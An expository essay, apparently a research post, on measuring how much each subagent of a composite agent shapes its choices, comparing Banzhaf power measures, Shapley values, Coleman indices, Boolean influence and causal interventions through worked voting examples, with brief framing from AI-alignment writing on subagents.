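# Measuring how much a subagent influences an agent's decisions: power indices, Shapley values and causal measures

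## What does it mean to ask how much a subagent shapes a choice?

In decision theory and AI research, an agent is anything whose behaviour people can usefully describe as choosing actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, a firm or a chess program. Some agents are easier to describe as a group. A subagent is a part of an agent that one models as having its own preferences or verdicts about what the whole should do, and the agent's choice results from combining the subagents' states. One can then ask how much each subagent shapes the choice. Scholars have asked the same question about members of voting bodies since at least the 1940s, and much of their mathematics also applies to subagents. Voting-power indices count how often one member's vote would decide the outcome. The Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total among the members who produced it. Causal measures record what happens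 when someone changes one part from outside.

Some claims about AI depend on what we mean by a subagent's influence. In *Coalitional agency*, Richard Ngo (2024) pictures an AI's goals as subagents that bargain with each other. He suggests that a "dumb" subagent might keep significant influence among much cleverer ones because it locked that influence in earlier, and that a human-aligned subagent might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never does. Ngo calls these ideas speculative and vague, and they will stay vague until somebody defines what "influence" measures. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit (2024) considers the lack of mathematics for agents made of other agents a critical gap in AI safety.

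### Why describe one agent as several?

The usual model gives an agent a single utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome, and the agent takes the available outcome with the highest number. This only works if the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, it prefers one or counts them as equally good. *There are no coherence theorems* (Elliott Thornley, 2023) lists completeness among the four axioms of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the standard result on when one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility.

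John Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) starts with an agent that breaks this condition without obvious harm. The agent prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese, and likes a pizza with both toppings best. If it has pepperoni alone or mushroom alone, it won't swap one for the other, whereas an indifferent agent would swap in either direction for free. A trader can't drain its money through a cycle of trades, because its preferences contain no cycle.

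A committee of two behaves this way. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and neither cares whether the other's topping is added. They change the pizza only if the change leaves neither of them worse off. We can write each pizza as a pair of utilities, with the pepperoni-lover's first. Plain cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushroom is (0, 1) and both toppings together are (1, 1). The committee allows the move from (0, 0) to (1, 0) because neither member loses by it. The pepperoni-lover blocks the move from (1, 0) to (0, 1) because they would lose a point, and the mushroom-lover blocks the reverse move for the same reason.

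The same construction works for any preferences without cycles. The options can be placed in a space with enough dimensions that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Each dimension is one member's utility, so the smallest number of dimensions that works, called the order dimension, is the size of the smallest committee that reproduces the agent's behaviour. The pizza-eater's committee needs two members. A finite committee is always enough when there are finitely many options, but may not be when there are infinitely many.

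Wentworth's main real-world example is a financial market. Each trader's wealth is a hidden variable that depends on the path trading takes, and when it changes, the market as a whole holds a different portfolio even at the same prices. So the market has no single utility function in general, although every trader may have one. He conjectures that humans also resemble committees of subagents.

The argument describes behaviour from outside. It doesn't identify two members inside the pizza-eater, or even determine what preferences such members would have, because a different committee fits the same choices. In that committee, one member ranks cheese lowest, then mushroom, then pepperoni, then both toppings, and the other swaps mushroom and pepperoni. Whether any part of a real system should be called a "subagent" is a separate question.

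Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees are stable. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and David Lorell, 2023) uses a harder case, in which two people share a pizza and either can veto a change. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John ranks anchovy below both and David ranks it above both. The pair therefore has no shared ranking of anchovy against the other two. A utility function can't treat these gaps as ties, because anchovy would then equal both mushroom and pepperoni, making those two equal. John vetoes the step from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes the step from anchovy to pepperoni, so the pair can get stuck with mushroom. They could instead sign a contract beforehand under which each gives up his veto with some probability, chosen so that they end up with anchovy exactly as often as before. The only net change is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni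 pizzas, so both men gain. The contract completes the pair's preferences, and a committee that keeps making such deals ends up as a single utility maximiser.

The argument has a gap. The vetoes do damage because the traders judge each offer by itself. Sami Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that an agent can keep incomplete preferences and still never follow a plan that is worse than another available plan, provided it looks ahead and rules out plans that are worse than an earlier option. That seems right, though it requires foresight that a simple veto committee lacks. The more useful lesson for measuring influence is that a subagent's influence depends on how the subagents are combined, since John's tastes are the same before and after the contract but his influence on the outcome changes.

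Vetoes are only one way to combine subagents. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, treat each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the next word a language model will produce. They combine subagents by logarithmic pooling, which raises each subagent's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies the results and rescales them to sum to 1. They chose this rule partly because many networks end by computing scores, which a standard function turns into probabilities. Any way of splitting those scores into a sum corresponds to a logarithmic pool.

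### A vocabulary, and an example with three members

A much smaller case is enough to show the difficulties. An agent has three subagents, A, B and C, and each says yes or no to a proposed action. The agent acts only if A says yes and at least one of B and C says yes. For example, the agent could be a person deciding whether to go to a party, where A checks that the evening is free, B wants the food and C wants the company.

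The sentence that begins "the agent acts only if" states the decision rule, which is the function from the subagents' states to the agent's choice. For example, the rule turns "A yes, B no, C yes" into "act".

A coalition is any set of subagents, such as {A, C}. Its members need not have a pact or shared plan. Here, the subagents in a coalition say yes and those outside it say no.

A game, in the technical sense, is a function v that assigns a number to every coalition. Here v is 1 if the coalition's yes votes are enough for action and 0 otherwise. So v is 1 for {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, B, C}, and 0 for the other five coalitions, including the empty one. This is a simple game, meaning that every coalition either wins (v = 1) or loses (v = 0), and adding members never turns a win into a loss.

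A member's marginal contribution to a coalition is the change in v when that member joins it. B's marginal contribution to {A} is 1, because {A} loses and {A, B} wins, but its marginal contribution to {A, C} is 0, because {A, C} already wins. A subagent's marginal contribution can therefore vary by coalition even under the same rule, and much of the disagreement between measures of influence is about how to average these values.

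An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and cuts it off from its usual causes. For example, we could force B to say no, whatever B would otherwise have said. Waiting until B happens to say no wouldn't be an intervention, because whatever turned B against the party may have turned C against it as well.

### Four quantities that go by the name of influence

Napel's survey *Voting Power* says there are so many indices because "power" and "influence", which the literature often uses as synonyms, have several meanings. At least four quantities need separating.

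Formal weight is what the rules assign, such as a number of votes or an exponent in a logarithmic pool. A subagent can have formal weight and still have no influence. Nassau County in New York once gave its six districts 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes (Lumen Learning, *Weighted Voting*), so a majority was 58 of 115. Any two of the three largest districts could reach 58, but one of them together with all three small districts could reach at most 56. North Hempstead's 21 votes could therefore never change a result, and a worked solution from Moravian University gives it a score of zero, the same as the two districts with 2 votes each. *Voting power*, on the mathematics blog Numbers and Shapes, describes another case, from the early years of European integration. Luxembourg had 1 vote, every other state had an even number, and a motion needed 12. The others could never total exactly 11, so Luxembourg's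 vote could never change the result. If another state with one vote had joined and the threshold had stayed at 12, Luxembourg would have gained some influence even though its share of the votes fell.

The same mistake is possible with subagents. Suppose an agent chooses the outcome with the highest probability in a logarithmic pool of two subagents. If the subagent with weight 0.9 considers all outcomes equally likely, the subagent with weight 0.1 alone determines the choice.

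A subagent is pivotal if changing its own vote would change the result while the other votes stay fixed. Its chance of deciding the outcome is the probability that it is pivotal, which depends on how the others are assumed to vote. Under the Banzhaf measure, for instance, each of the others votes yes or no independently with probability 1/2.

A share of credit divides a fixed total among the members, and the Shapley value is the best-known way to do it. This share is different from a member's chance of deciding the outcome. *A Priori Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004) separates a voter's potential influence over a decision (I-power) from the voter's expected share of a fixed prize that goes to the winners (P-power). *Voting power measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2005) traces how earlier writers confused the two by treating influence as a divisible payoff with a constant sum.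 For example, if three equal subagents must all agree before the agent acts, each is pivotal only when both others say yes, which has probability 1/4 if the others each say yes or no independently and with equal probability. Under majority rule, each is pivotal when the other two split, which has probability 1/2. Each subagent's chance of deciding is therefore twice as high under majority rule, while an equal share of the credit is one third under both rules.

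Finally, the question can be about the causal effect of changing a subagent in the actual system, which depends on facts that the decision rule leaves out. Suppose, in the three-member example, that everybody says yes but B merely copies C. If B is forced to say no, C still says yes, so the agent acts. If C is forced to say no, B does too, so the agent does not act. B and C have equal formal standing because the rule treats them identically. Any measure that is based only on the rule and treats members alike must therefore score them equally, even though only the intervention on C changes the action.

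### Why not remove one part at a time?

The most natural test of influence is to change one subagent, hold the others fixed, and see whether the outcome changes. The result is called the leave-one-out effect. Suppose A, B and C each independently decide yes, and the agent acts. Reversing A's decision alone stops the agent from acting, so A's effect is 1. If only B's decision is reversed, the agent still acts because C's yes is enough, so B's effect is 0, and C's effect is 0 for the same reason.

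B and C together affect the choice, even though these numbers attribute all the influence to A. If B and C both say no, the agent does not act, so removing both because their effects are 0 would leave an agent that never acts. C's effect is 0 only while B is present, and it rises to 1 once B is removed. The total doesn't reveal this problem, because the numbers still add up to 1, the size of the whole change from not acting to acting.

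Adding up the leave-one-out effects misses influence when parts are redundant, but it also counts the same influence several times when parts are jointly necessary. If the rule instead requires all three parts to agree, and all three say yes, each leave-one-out effect is 1 and the effects sum to 3, although only one action was at stake.

Testing pairs as well as single members fixes the first mistake, since reversing B and C together has an effect of 1. With more members, groups of three or four can back each other up, and in the worst case one has to test every coalition. There are 8 coalitions for three subagents, 1,024 for ten and more than a billion for thirty.

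All eight values of the three-member game are known, but they don't settle how to score its members. B and C play interchangeable parts, so they should presumably score the same, but it is still unclear how large A's score should be relative to theirs. Dubey and Shapley (1979), in *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, describe two rival ways of counting, which they call comparable but not equivalent. The Banzhaf index counts the ways in which a voter can swing the outcome, and the Shapley–Shubik index counts the orders of support in which a voter is pivotal. One open question is which measure suits which purpose, since someone designing a decision rule before anybody's preferences are known wants something different from someone assigning credit afterwards, or someone predicting what tampering with a part will do.

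The other question is whether the inputs are available. Nassau County published its weights, and the rule for A, B and C is stipulated. A trained neural network doesn't come with a list of its subagents or a statement of how they combine, so researchers have to run experiments on the network to find a value for each coalition.

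## How often does one subagent's vote decide the outcome?

Because the Banzhaf measure has each of the other members vote yes or no independently with probability 1/2, every combination of their votes is equally likely, and one can find a subagent's chance of being pivotal by counting. In a group of n members, the members other than i can form 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions. Count the ones that lose without i and win with i, then divide by 2ⁿ⁻¹. As a formula, with the sum running over every coalition S that leaves i out:

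β′(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / 2ⁿ⁻¹

The bracket is i's marginal contribution to S, which in a simple game is 1 if i is pivotal and 0 if not.

Take the agent that acts only if A says yes and at least one of B and C does too. B and C can form four coalitions: the empty one, {B}, {C} and {B, C}. Adding A turns the last three into winning coalitions, so A scores 3/4. For B, the four coalitions are the empty one, {A}, {C} and {A, C}. Adding B turns only {A} into a winning coalition, so B scores 1/4, and by symmetry so does C.

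The three scores add up to 5/4, which is more than 1 because two members can be pivotal at once. If A and B vote yes and C votes no, either A or B could stop the action by switching to no. Dividing each score by 5/4 gives the Banzhaf index, which is 3/5 for A and 1/5 each for B and C.

We can also use the measure to calculate how often the outcome matches a member's vote. Napel's survey *Voting power* gives the probability of a match under the same random voting as 1/2 plus half the Banzhaf measure, which is 7/8 for A and 5/8 for B and C. A member with no influence still matches the outcome half the time by chance, so the rate at which a subagent agrees with the agent's choices overstates its influence.

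Checking every coalition is impractical for large groups, but weighted voting rules allow a shortcut. The rule for A, B and C is the same as giving A two votes and the others one each, and requiring three votes for action. To score B, we multiply (1 + x²) for A by (1 + x) for C, which gives 1 + x + x² + x³. The coefficient of each power of x is the number of coalitions of A and C with that many votes. B is pivotal when the others have exactly two votes, and the coefficient of x² is 1, so B has one pivotal position. In a large group, many coalitions have the same total, and this method counts them together.

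For other rules, one can draw coalitions at random and record how often the member is pivotal. With ten thousand draws, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the true value. But if thirty subagents must all agree, each is pivotal in only one of more than 500 million combinations of the other subagents' votes, and the estimate will almost certainly be zero.

### A measure with several inventors

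Lionel Penrose first published the idea in 1946, when the new United Nations had made people think about votes in a world assembly. He defined a voter's power as the voter's chance of being on the winning side minus one half. This is half the modern measure, and he doubled it in a 1952 booklet. He also worked out how much power each country's single delegate should have if citizens are to be treated equally. A citizen's chance of tipping a vote inside a country is inversely proportional to the square root of the population, so a country with four times as many people should get a delegate with twice the power.

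Hardly anyone noticed, and in 1965 John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented the approach while arguing about weighted voting in legislatures. In his article, he counted the situations in which a legislator can change the result and compared two legislators by the ratio of their counts. Felsenthal and Machover point out that the article doesn't propose the measure or the index named after him. Banzhaf even denied making any assumption about how likely the situations were, although without one he had no reason to count them equally. By 1968, in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, he was calling the combinations equally likely and measuring power as a fraction of them, and his followers added the index.

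Douglas Rae reached a close variant in 1969 by asking how often a voter gets the result they voted for, and the sociologist James Coleman published his own version in 1971. In 1980, Brian Barry dismissed the Banzhaf index as a "gimmick" and proposed a measure of "decisiveness" instead. Machover points out in *Notions of A Priori Voting Power* that Barry's measure is exactly Penrose's original one.

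The inventors all treated the combinations of votes as equally likely, or very nearly so. Their agreement on the Banzhaf measure mostly shows what follows from that assumption, and it can't show that subagents vote that way. Machover takes this history as support for his view that any serious attempt to measure influence must lead to the Banzhaf measure, which seems too strong.

### Blocking an action and starting one

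Coleman thought a single number per member left out something important. An early version of his paper, Coleman (1968), *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguishes a member's power to initiate action, a member's power to prevent it, and the whole body's power to act. Leech (2002), *The use of Coleman's power indices to inform the choice of voting rule*, sets out the formulas, which require counting only the winning coalitions, the losing coalitions and each member's pivotal positions.

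The agent's power to act is the share of all coalitions that win, which is 3/8 in the example. A member's power to prevent action is its number of pivotal positions divided by the number of winning coalitions. This is the chance that the member could have stopped an action, given that the agent acts. Its power to initiate action is its number of pivotal positions divided by the number of losing coalitions. This is the chance that the member could have brought about an action, given that the agent doesn't act.

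| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal positions | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf measure | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Banzhaf index | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Power to prevent action | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Power to initiate action | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last row matches the index only by coincidence, because this example happens to have five pivotal positions and five losing coalitions.

A can stop every action but needs help from B or C to start one. Leech gives the real example of the International Monetary Fund, where the voting system guarantees the United States a veto over certain decisions. The United States therefore has complete power to prevent those decisions but much less power to bring them about.

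The Banzhaf measure is the harmonic mean of the power to prevent and the power to initiate. For A, this is 2/(1 + 5/3) = 3/4. Very different rules can give the same Banzhaf measure. If three subagents must all agree before the agent acts, each has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/7. If any one of them can trigger the action alone, each still has a Banzhaf measure of 1/4, but the power to prevent is 1/7 and the power to initiate is 1. The difference between these rules matters a great deal if the action is dangerous. The two powers are equal to each other, and to the Banzhaf measure, when exactly half of all coalitions win, as happens under simple majority with an odd number of voters.

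A voting body as a whole can have little power to act. Coleman found that the original rules of the UN Security Council nearly immobilised it, and that enlarging the council made this worse. If we ignore abstentions, the original rules required seven of eleven votes, including those of all five permanent members, and 2.8% of the possible combinations of votes passed a motion. The enlarged council requires nine of fifteen votes, with the same five vetoes, and 2.6% of combinations pass a motion.

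### What the index hides

The gap in influence between unanimity and majority rule widens as a body grows. In Machover's example of two bodies with seven voters each, a member under unanimity is pivotal in only one of the 64 possible combinations of the others' votes. Under simple majority, a member is pivotal whenever the other six split three against three, which happens in 20 of the 64 combinations (5/16). Every member therefore has twenty times as much influence under majority rule, but the Banzhaf index is 1/7 for everyone in both bodies.

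In Wentworth's committees of subagents, any member can veto a change. If seven subagents vote at random on each proposal, the agent accepts one proposal in 128. A subagent's vote decides the outcome only when the other six all accept, which happens one time in 64. The index gives all seven equal power but doesn't show how rarely the agent changes anything. Subagents that tend to agree would accept changes more often, so 1/64 describes the voting rule and shouldn't be read as a forecast for a particular committee.

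A subagent that votes with each of the others as often as against them would be better off under majority rule, where the outcome matches its vote about 66% of the time, compared with 51% under unanimity. Machover notes that a voter who expects to disagree with the others would prefer unanimity, and calls this "the Thatcher-in-Europe syndrome". A subagent with unusual preferences could have the same reason to keep its veto.

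The index can even fall when a voter becomes more likely to be pivotal. In an example from Felsenthal and Machover, three voters must all agree, and then a fourth joins while the number of votes required stays at three. Each original voter's probability of being pivotal rises from 1/4 to 3/8, because a voter is now pivotal when exactly two of the other three say yes. But the index falls from 1/3 to 1/4, because it divides by a total that has grown. Anyone who compared the two rules by the index would wrongly conclude that the newcomer had reduced the original members' influence.

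The scores can also add up to far more than 1. In a majority vote among 101 subagents, each is pivotal about 8% of the time, so the total is about 8. The index is fine for comparing subagents under one rule, but comparing the same subagent under two rules requires the measure itself.

### The influence of a variable on a Boolean function

Computer scientists arrived at the same quantity by studying a problem about cheating. Suppose a group tries to produce a fair coin flip by having each person announce a random bit, then applying an agreed function to all the bits. Someone who waits to hear the others' bits can choose the result whenever those bits don't already determine it. Ben-Or and Linial (1985), in *Collective Coin Flipping, Robust Voting Schemes and Minima of Banzhaf Values*, looked for functions that cheaters could bias only slightly.

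A rule that turns subagents' yes/no votes into a yes/no decision is a Boolean function whose variables are the votes. A variable's influence on such a function is the probability that changing it changes the output when all the other variables take random values. *Influence of a Set of Variables on a Boolean Function* (2021) credits Ben-Or and Linial with this notion.

In a simple game, influence in this sense equals the Banzhaf measure. Simple games are monotone, which means that adding a yes vote never turns a win into a loss. Each marginal contribution is therefore either 0 or 1, and the average contribution is how often the member's vote changes the outcome.

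Boolean influence and the Banzhaf index can differ for rules that aren't monotone. Suppose an agent acts if exactly one of two subagents, A and B, says yes. Changing either vote always changes the outcome, so each subagent has a Boolean influence of 1. But A's marginal contribution is +1 to the empty coalition and −1 to {B}, so the Banzhaf formula gives an average of 0. A yes from A causes action in one case and prevents it in the other. To measure how often a subagent's vote matters, one should average the absolute values of its marginal contributions. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel when v is a graded outcome, such as the amount of money an agent spends. Marichal and Mathonet (2014) study Banzhaf-style influence for functions with yes/no inputs and real-number outputs.

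The work on coin flipping also shows how little influence each member of a group can have. Requiring unanimity for a yes makes everyone's influence tiny, but the output is then nearly always no. A coin flip needs a balanced function, which gives yes and no equally often. Majority is balanced, and it gives each of n players an influence of about √(2/(πn)). Ben-Or and Linial found balanced functions that give each player significantly less influence. In their "tribes" function, players are divided into groups, and the output is yes if every member of at least one group votes yes. With 616 players in 88 groups of seven, the output is yes almost exactly half the time, and each player's influence is about 0.8%, compared with about 3.2% under majority.

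*More on the influence of variables on boolean functions*, Cherniavsky and Rudra's (2005) notes on a lecture by Linial, gives each player's influence in the tribes function as roughly proportional to (log n)/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that in every balanced function, at least one player has influence of at least that order. So if an agent's choice is to remain open, at least one of its subagents must keep some influence over it.

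### Four axioms that fix the measure

Dubey and Shapley showed in 1979 that the Banzhaf measure is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- Scores depend on the members' roles under the rule and not on their names.
- A member who is never pivotal scores zero.
- Take any two rules for the same members. Build a stricter rule, under which a coalition wins only if it wins under both, and a looser one, under which it wins if it wins under either. A member's scores under the stricter and looser rules must have the same sum as its scores under the original two. This is the transfer axiom.
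- The members' scores add up to the total number of pivotal positions divided by 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The example with A, B and C shows how these conditions determine the scores. Suppose first that the agent acts if A and B both say yes, whatever C says. C is never pivotal and scores 0. A and B have two pivotal positions each, so the total is 4/4 = 1, and they get 1/2 each because their roles are the same. Likewise, under a rule that requires A and C, those two get 1/2 each and B gets 0. The stricter combination of these rules requires all three members and has three pivotal positions, so each member gets 1/4. The looser combination is the rule we want to score, under which the agent acts if A and at least one of B and C say yes. The transfer axiom then gives A a score of 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/4 = 3/4, and B a score of 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 = 1/4. The general proof uses the same idea, because every simple game is a combination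 of rules that each require a particular coalition to agree.

The Banzhaf index fails the transfer axiom on this example. A's index is 1/2 under each of the two starting rules, for a total of 1. It is 1/3 under the stricter rule and 3/5 under the looser one, for a total of 14/15.

The axiomatic argument for the measure depends mostly on the last axiom. That axiom already mentions pivotal positions, so it won't convince anyone who doubts that influence means being pivotal, and Napel concedes that it is artificial. A better argument for the measure is that it gives the probability that a vote matters.

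A later set of axioms, in *Compound voting and the Banzhaf index*, avoids the problem. It keeps the transfer axiom and requires that no member's score is negative and at least one is positive. Its most important axiom applies to two-stage voting and requires a member's score to be its power within its own group multiplied by the power of the group's delegate in the final vote. Suppose B is a committee of three that decides by majority. Each of its members tips B's vote with probability 1/2, and B tips the agent's choice with probability 1/4, so each member's influence on the agent is 1/8. This axiom is easier to accept because the probabilities of independent events multiply.

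Dubey and Shapley's last condition distinguishes the Banzhaf measure from its main alternative, the Shapley–Shubik index. If we replace that condition with a requirement that the scores add up to 1, only the Shapley–Shubik index satisfies all four.

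## How does the Shapley value divide credit for a choice?

When scores must add up to 1, it is natural to read each one as a share of the credit. Lloyd Shapley (1953) originally introduced the method, in *A value for n-person games*, to put a number on the prospect of having to play a game, so that a player could compare it with other prospects. In *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, Shapley and Martin Shubik (1954) then applied the method to voting, including in the United States Congress. The Shapley value exists for any game, and for a simple game people call it the Shapley–Shubik index.

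### Joining one at a time

Suppose A, B and C say yes one after another. As before, the agent acts once A and at least one of B and C have said yes. In each of the six possible orders, one subagent's yes completes a winning coalition.

| Order of joining | Who completes the winning coalition |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

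A is pivotal in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each, so the Shapley–Shubik index is 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. The Banzhaf measure for the same rule is 3/4 for A and 1/4 each for B and C.

The Shapley value doesn't require the subagents to join the coalition in a particular order. If they always joined in the order A, B, C, B would complete the coalition every time and appear to deserve all the credit just because it came second. Averaging over all possible orders removes that advantage. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the result as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition that forms at random.

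The same procedure works for graded outcomes. Let v be the number of hours the person spends at the party. It is zero without A, and also with A alone. With A and B the person stays two hours for the food, and with A and C three hours for the company. With all three the person stays four hours rather than five, because some of the eating and talking overlaps. In the order A, B, C, A adds nothing, B adds two hours and C adds another two. In the order C, B, A, the first two add nothing and A adds all four. The average over the six orders is 2⅙ hours for A, ⅔ of an hour for B and 1⅙ hours for C, which sum to four hours.

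Ten subagents have 3,628,800 orders, but we don't have to list them. A member's marginal contribution depends on who has already joined and not on the sequence in which they came. If the members of S joined before i, they could have arrived in |S|! orders, and the n − |S| − 1 members still to come can follow in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting the orders that share the same S gives the usual formula, in which the sum again runs over every coalition S that leaves i out:

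φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

With three members, the weight in the first bracket is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each one-member coalition and 1/3 for the two-member coalition. A turns {B}, {C} and {B, C} into winning coalitions, so its value is 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 2/3. B turns only {A} into a winning coalition, so its value is 1/6, as in the table.

Grouping orders also makes the Shapley value easy to compute in some large cases. In the UN Security Council, if we ignore abstentions, an elected member completes a winning coalition only when all five permanent members and exactly three other elected members have joined before it. That happens in about 0.19% of orders. The ten elected members together get less than 2% of the credit, and each permanent member gets about 19.6%.

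Where no such shortcut exists, one can draw orders at random and average the marginal contributions. The contributions in each order sum to the full total, so the estimates do too, even when individual estimates are inaccurate.

### Are the axioms reasonable for subagents?

Four conditions single out the Shapley value among all the ways of scoring the members of a game:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the value of the coalition that contains everybody.
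- Symmetry: two members that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
- Null player: a member that never makes a difference scores zero.
- Additivity: if we add two games together, a member's score in the combined game is the sum of its scores in the two.

Shapley himself used three conditions, because one of them covered both efficiency and null player, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*.

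Symmetry is hard to object to if v is all we know, though it gives B and C equal credit even when B just copies C.

The null player condition is also sensible, provided that v covers everything a subagent does. A subagent whose vote never matters but which persuades the others would count as null in a game based only on votes. The other three conditions don't imply this one, because dividing the total equally among all members is efficient, symmetric and additive, yet rewards members that do nothing. Nuño Sempere's *Shapley values*, an essay about giving credit to charities and donors, mistakenly suggests that the null player condition can be derived from the other three.

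Additivity lets us calculate a subagent's credit for each part of a decision separately and then add the results. If three subagents decide how much an agent spends on food and how much on taxis, a subagent's credit for total spending is its credit for the food plus its credit for the taxis. This works because amounts of money can be added, but it works less well if v is supposed to measure how good the outcome is, since we then have to say for whom. Following earlier game theory, Shapley assumed that utility is objective and that players can transfer it to each other. Wentworth's pepperoni-lover and mushroom-lover have no such shared utility. It is safer to let v measure something the agent does, such as the hours or money it spends or its probability of acting.

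The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. We can replace both additivity and the null player condition with the requirement that a member's score depend only on its own marginal contributions. Together with efficiency and symmetry, this still leads to the Shapley value. This seems a better starting point for subagents, because we want to measure B's effect on the outcome. The Banzhaf measure is also symmetric and depends only on a member's own marginal contributions, so efficiency is the only one of these three conditions that distinguishes the two measures.

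### Is there a fixed total to share?

Efficiency is plausible when there is something to divide. The person spent four hours at the party, and we can ask how many of those hours were due to the food. Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, call efficiency natural for fair division but not for describing what to expect from a particular role in a game. They drop it and derive a family of measures that average a member's marginal contributions, with weights that depend on the size of the coalition. The Shapley value is the only efficient measure in the family.

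For a yes/no choice, the subagents' Shapley values add up to 1 under any rule that makes the agent act when all its subagents say yes. Three equal subagents therefore get 1/3 each, whether the action needs all three to agree, any two or only one. Einy and Haimanko (2011), in *Characterization of the Shapley-Shubik Power Index Without the Efficiency Axiom*, point out that fixing the total does no harm when we compare members under one rule, but may distort comparisons between rules, as it does when applied to the Banzhaf index.

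The total can also be zero even when the subagents have influence. Suppose an agent acts if exactly one of A and B says yes. When both say yes, it doesn't act, so the value to divide is 0. Efficiency and symmetry then force both scores to 0, although either subagent can always reverse the choice by changing its answer.

Credit for a particular choice also depends on which coalition actually made it. The shares 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 describe the rule in the abstract, or an occasion on which all three subagents said yes. If only A and B said yes, the coalition was {A, B}, and neither could have produced the action without the other, so the same method gives them 1/2 each.

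So efficiency makes sense for dividing credit for an outcome, but I don't expect it to make sense for measuring how much a subagent can do.

### Why only one formula fits

The proof that the four axioms allow only one value is short. It uses unanimity games, which also give a quick way to calculate the value. In the unanimity game for a coalition T, a coalition is worth 1 if it contains every member of T and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine every player's score in this game. Players outside T never make a difference, so they get 0. Members of T all play the same part, so they get equal scores, and efficiency makes each score 1 divided by the size of T. If the game is worth c instead of 1, the members of T share c equally.

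Every game can be written as a weighted sum of unanimity games in exactly one way. A coalition's weight is its value minus the weights of all its smaller subsets, so the weights are calculated from the smallest coalitions up. In the party example, single subagents produce no hours, so their weights are 0. {A, B} gets a weight of 2 and {A, C} a weight of 3. All three together produce four hours, but the weights of the two pairs already add up to five, so {A, B, C} gets a weight of −1. The negative weight corrects for the overlap between eating and talking.

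By additivity, each subagent's score is the sum of its scores in these pieces. A gets half of 2, half of 3 and a third of −1, which is 2⅙. B gets half of 2 and a third of −1, which is ⅔, and C gets half of 3 and a third of −1, which is 1⅙. Averaging over the orders gave the same numbers. The same steps work for any game, so at most one value can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders does.

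*Uniqueness of the Shapley value* (1989) shows that the axioms only have to hold for games we can build by adding and subtracting the original game and its subgames, which are the games we get by leaving some members out. This answers much of the objection that the argument relies on many other games, when it isn't obvious why our views about other decision rules should settle how to credit an agent's subagents. In the yes/no example, leaving out C gives the unanimity game for A and B, and leaving out B gives the one for A and C. Adding these two and subtracting the original game gives the unanimity game for all three. The proof uses only the original game and these three unanimity games.

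### Replacing additivity for yes/no choices

The additivity axiom never applies within the class of simple games, where every coalition is worth 0 or 1. If we add the game that requires A and B to the game that requires A and C, the coalition of all three is worth 2, so the sum is not a simple game. The same thing happens with any two simple games that the full coalition wins. Pradeep Dubey (1975) showed in *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* that Shapley's axioms therefore don't determine a unique value for simple games. The Banzhaf index, for example, is also efficient and symmetric and gives null players zero.

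Dubey restored uniqueness with the transfer axiom, which relates the scores under two rules to the scores under their stricter and looser combinations. The scores now add up to 1, so each subagent gets 1/3 under the rule that requires all three. In the example, A's score is therefore 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and B's is 1/2 + 0 − 1/3 = 1/6.

The game theorist Malawski objects that the transfer axiom is mathematically convenient but has no natural interpretation. I think an equivalent version, quoted by Einy and Haimanko, meets this objection. It requires that making the same extra coalitions winning changes each member's score by the same amount, whatever the starting rule. For example, if a rule needs A and B, letting {A, C} win as well moves A from 1/2 to 2/3, B from 1/2 to 1/6, and C from 0 to 1/6. If the rule instead needs all three, the same addition moves A from 1/3 to 1/2, B from 1/3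 to 0, and C from 1/3 to 1/2. In both cases A and C gain 1/6 and B loses 1/3. The changes are the same because the addition matters only in the two orders where A and C both join before B, and in those orders the deciding position moves from B to whichever of A and C joined second.

Einy and Haimanko later replaced efficiency with a weaker gain-loss axiom, which says that if one member's score is higher under one rule than under another, some other member's score must be lower. The axiom doesn't specify which member's score is lower or by how much. Together with transfer, symmetry and the null player condition, it allows only the Shapley–Shubik index and fixed multiples of it. A slightly stronger null player condition, which makes a dictator score 1, leaves only the index itself.

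The gain-loss axiom is formally weaker than efficiency, but it keeps the part of efficiency that people are likely to dispute. When equal members vote under a rule that requires a certain number of votes, symmetry gives them all the same score. A change in the threshold that raised one score would therefore raise them all, which the gain-loss axiom forbids. So everyone must score the same under unanimity as under majority rule. By contrast, with seven voters, the Banzhaf measure is twenty times as high under majority rule as under unanimity. Someone who rejected efficiency because majority rule gives every member more say has the same reason to reject the gain-loss axiom.

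The axiom also doesn't carry over neatly to graded games. If the person stays eight hours instead of four, everyone's credit can go up, so the Shapley value itself violates the axiom. Einy and Haimanko can fix this by comparing only games with equal totals, but they admit the axiom then loses much of its appeal.

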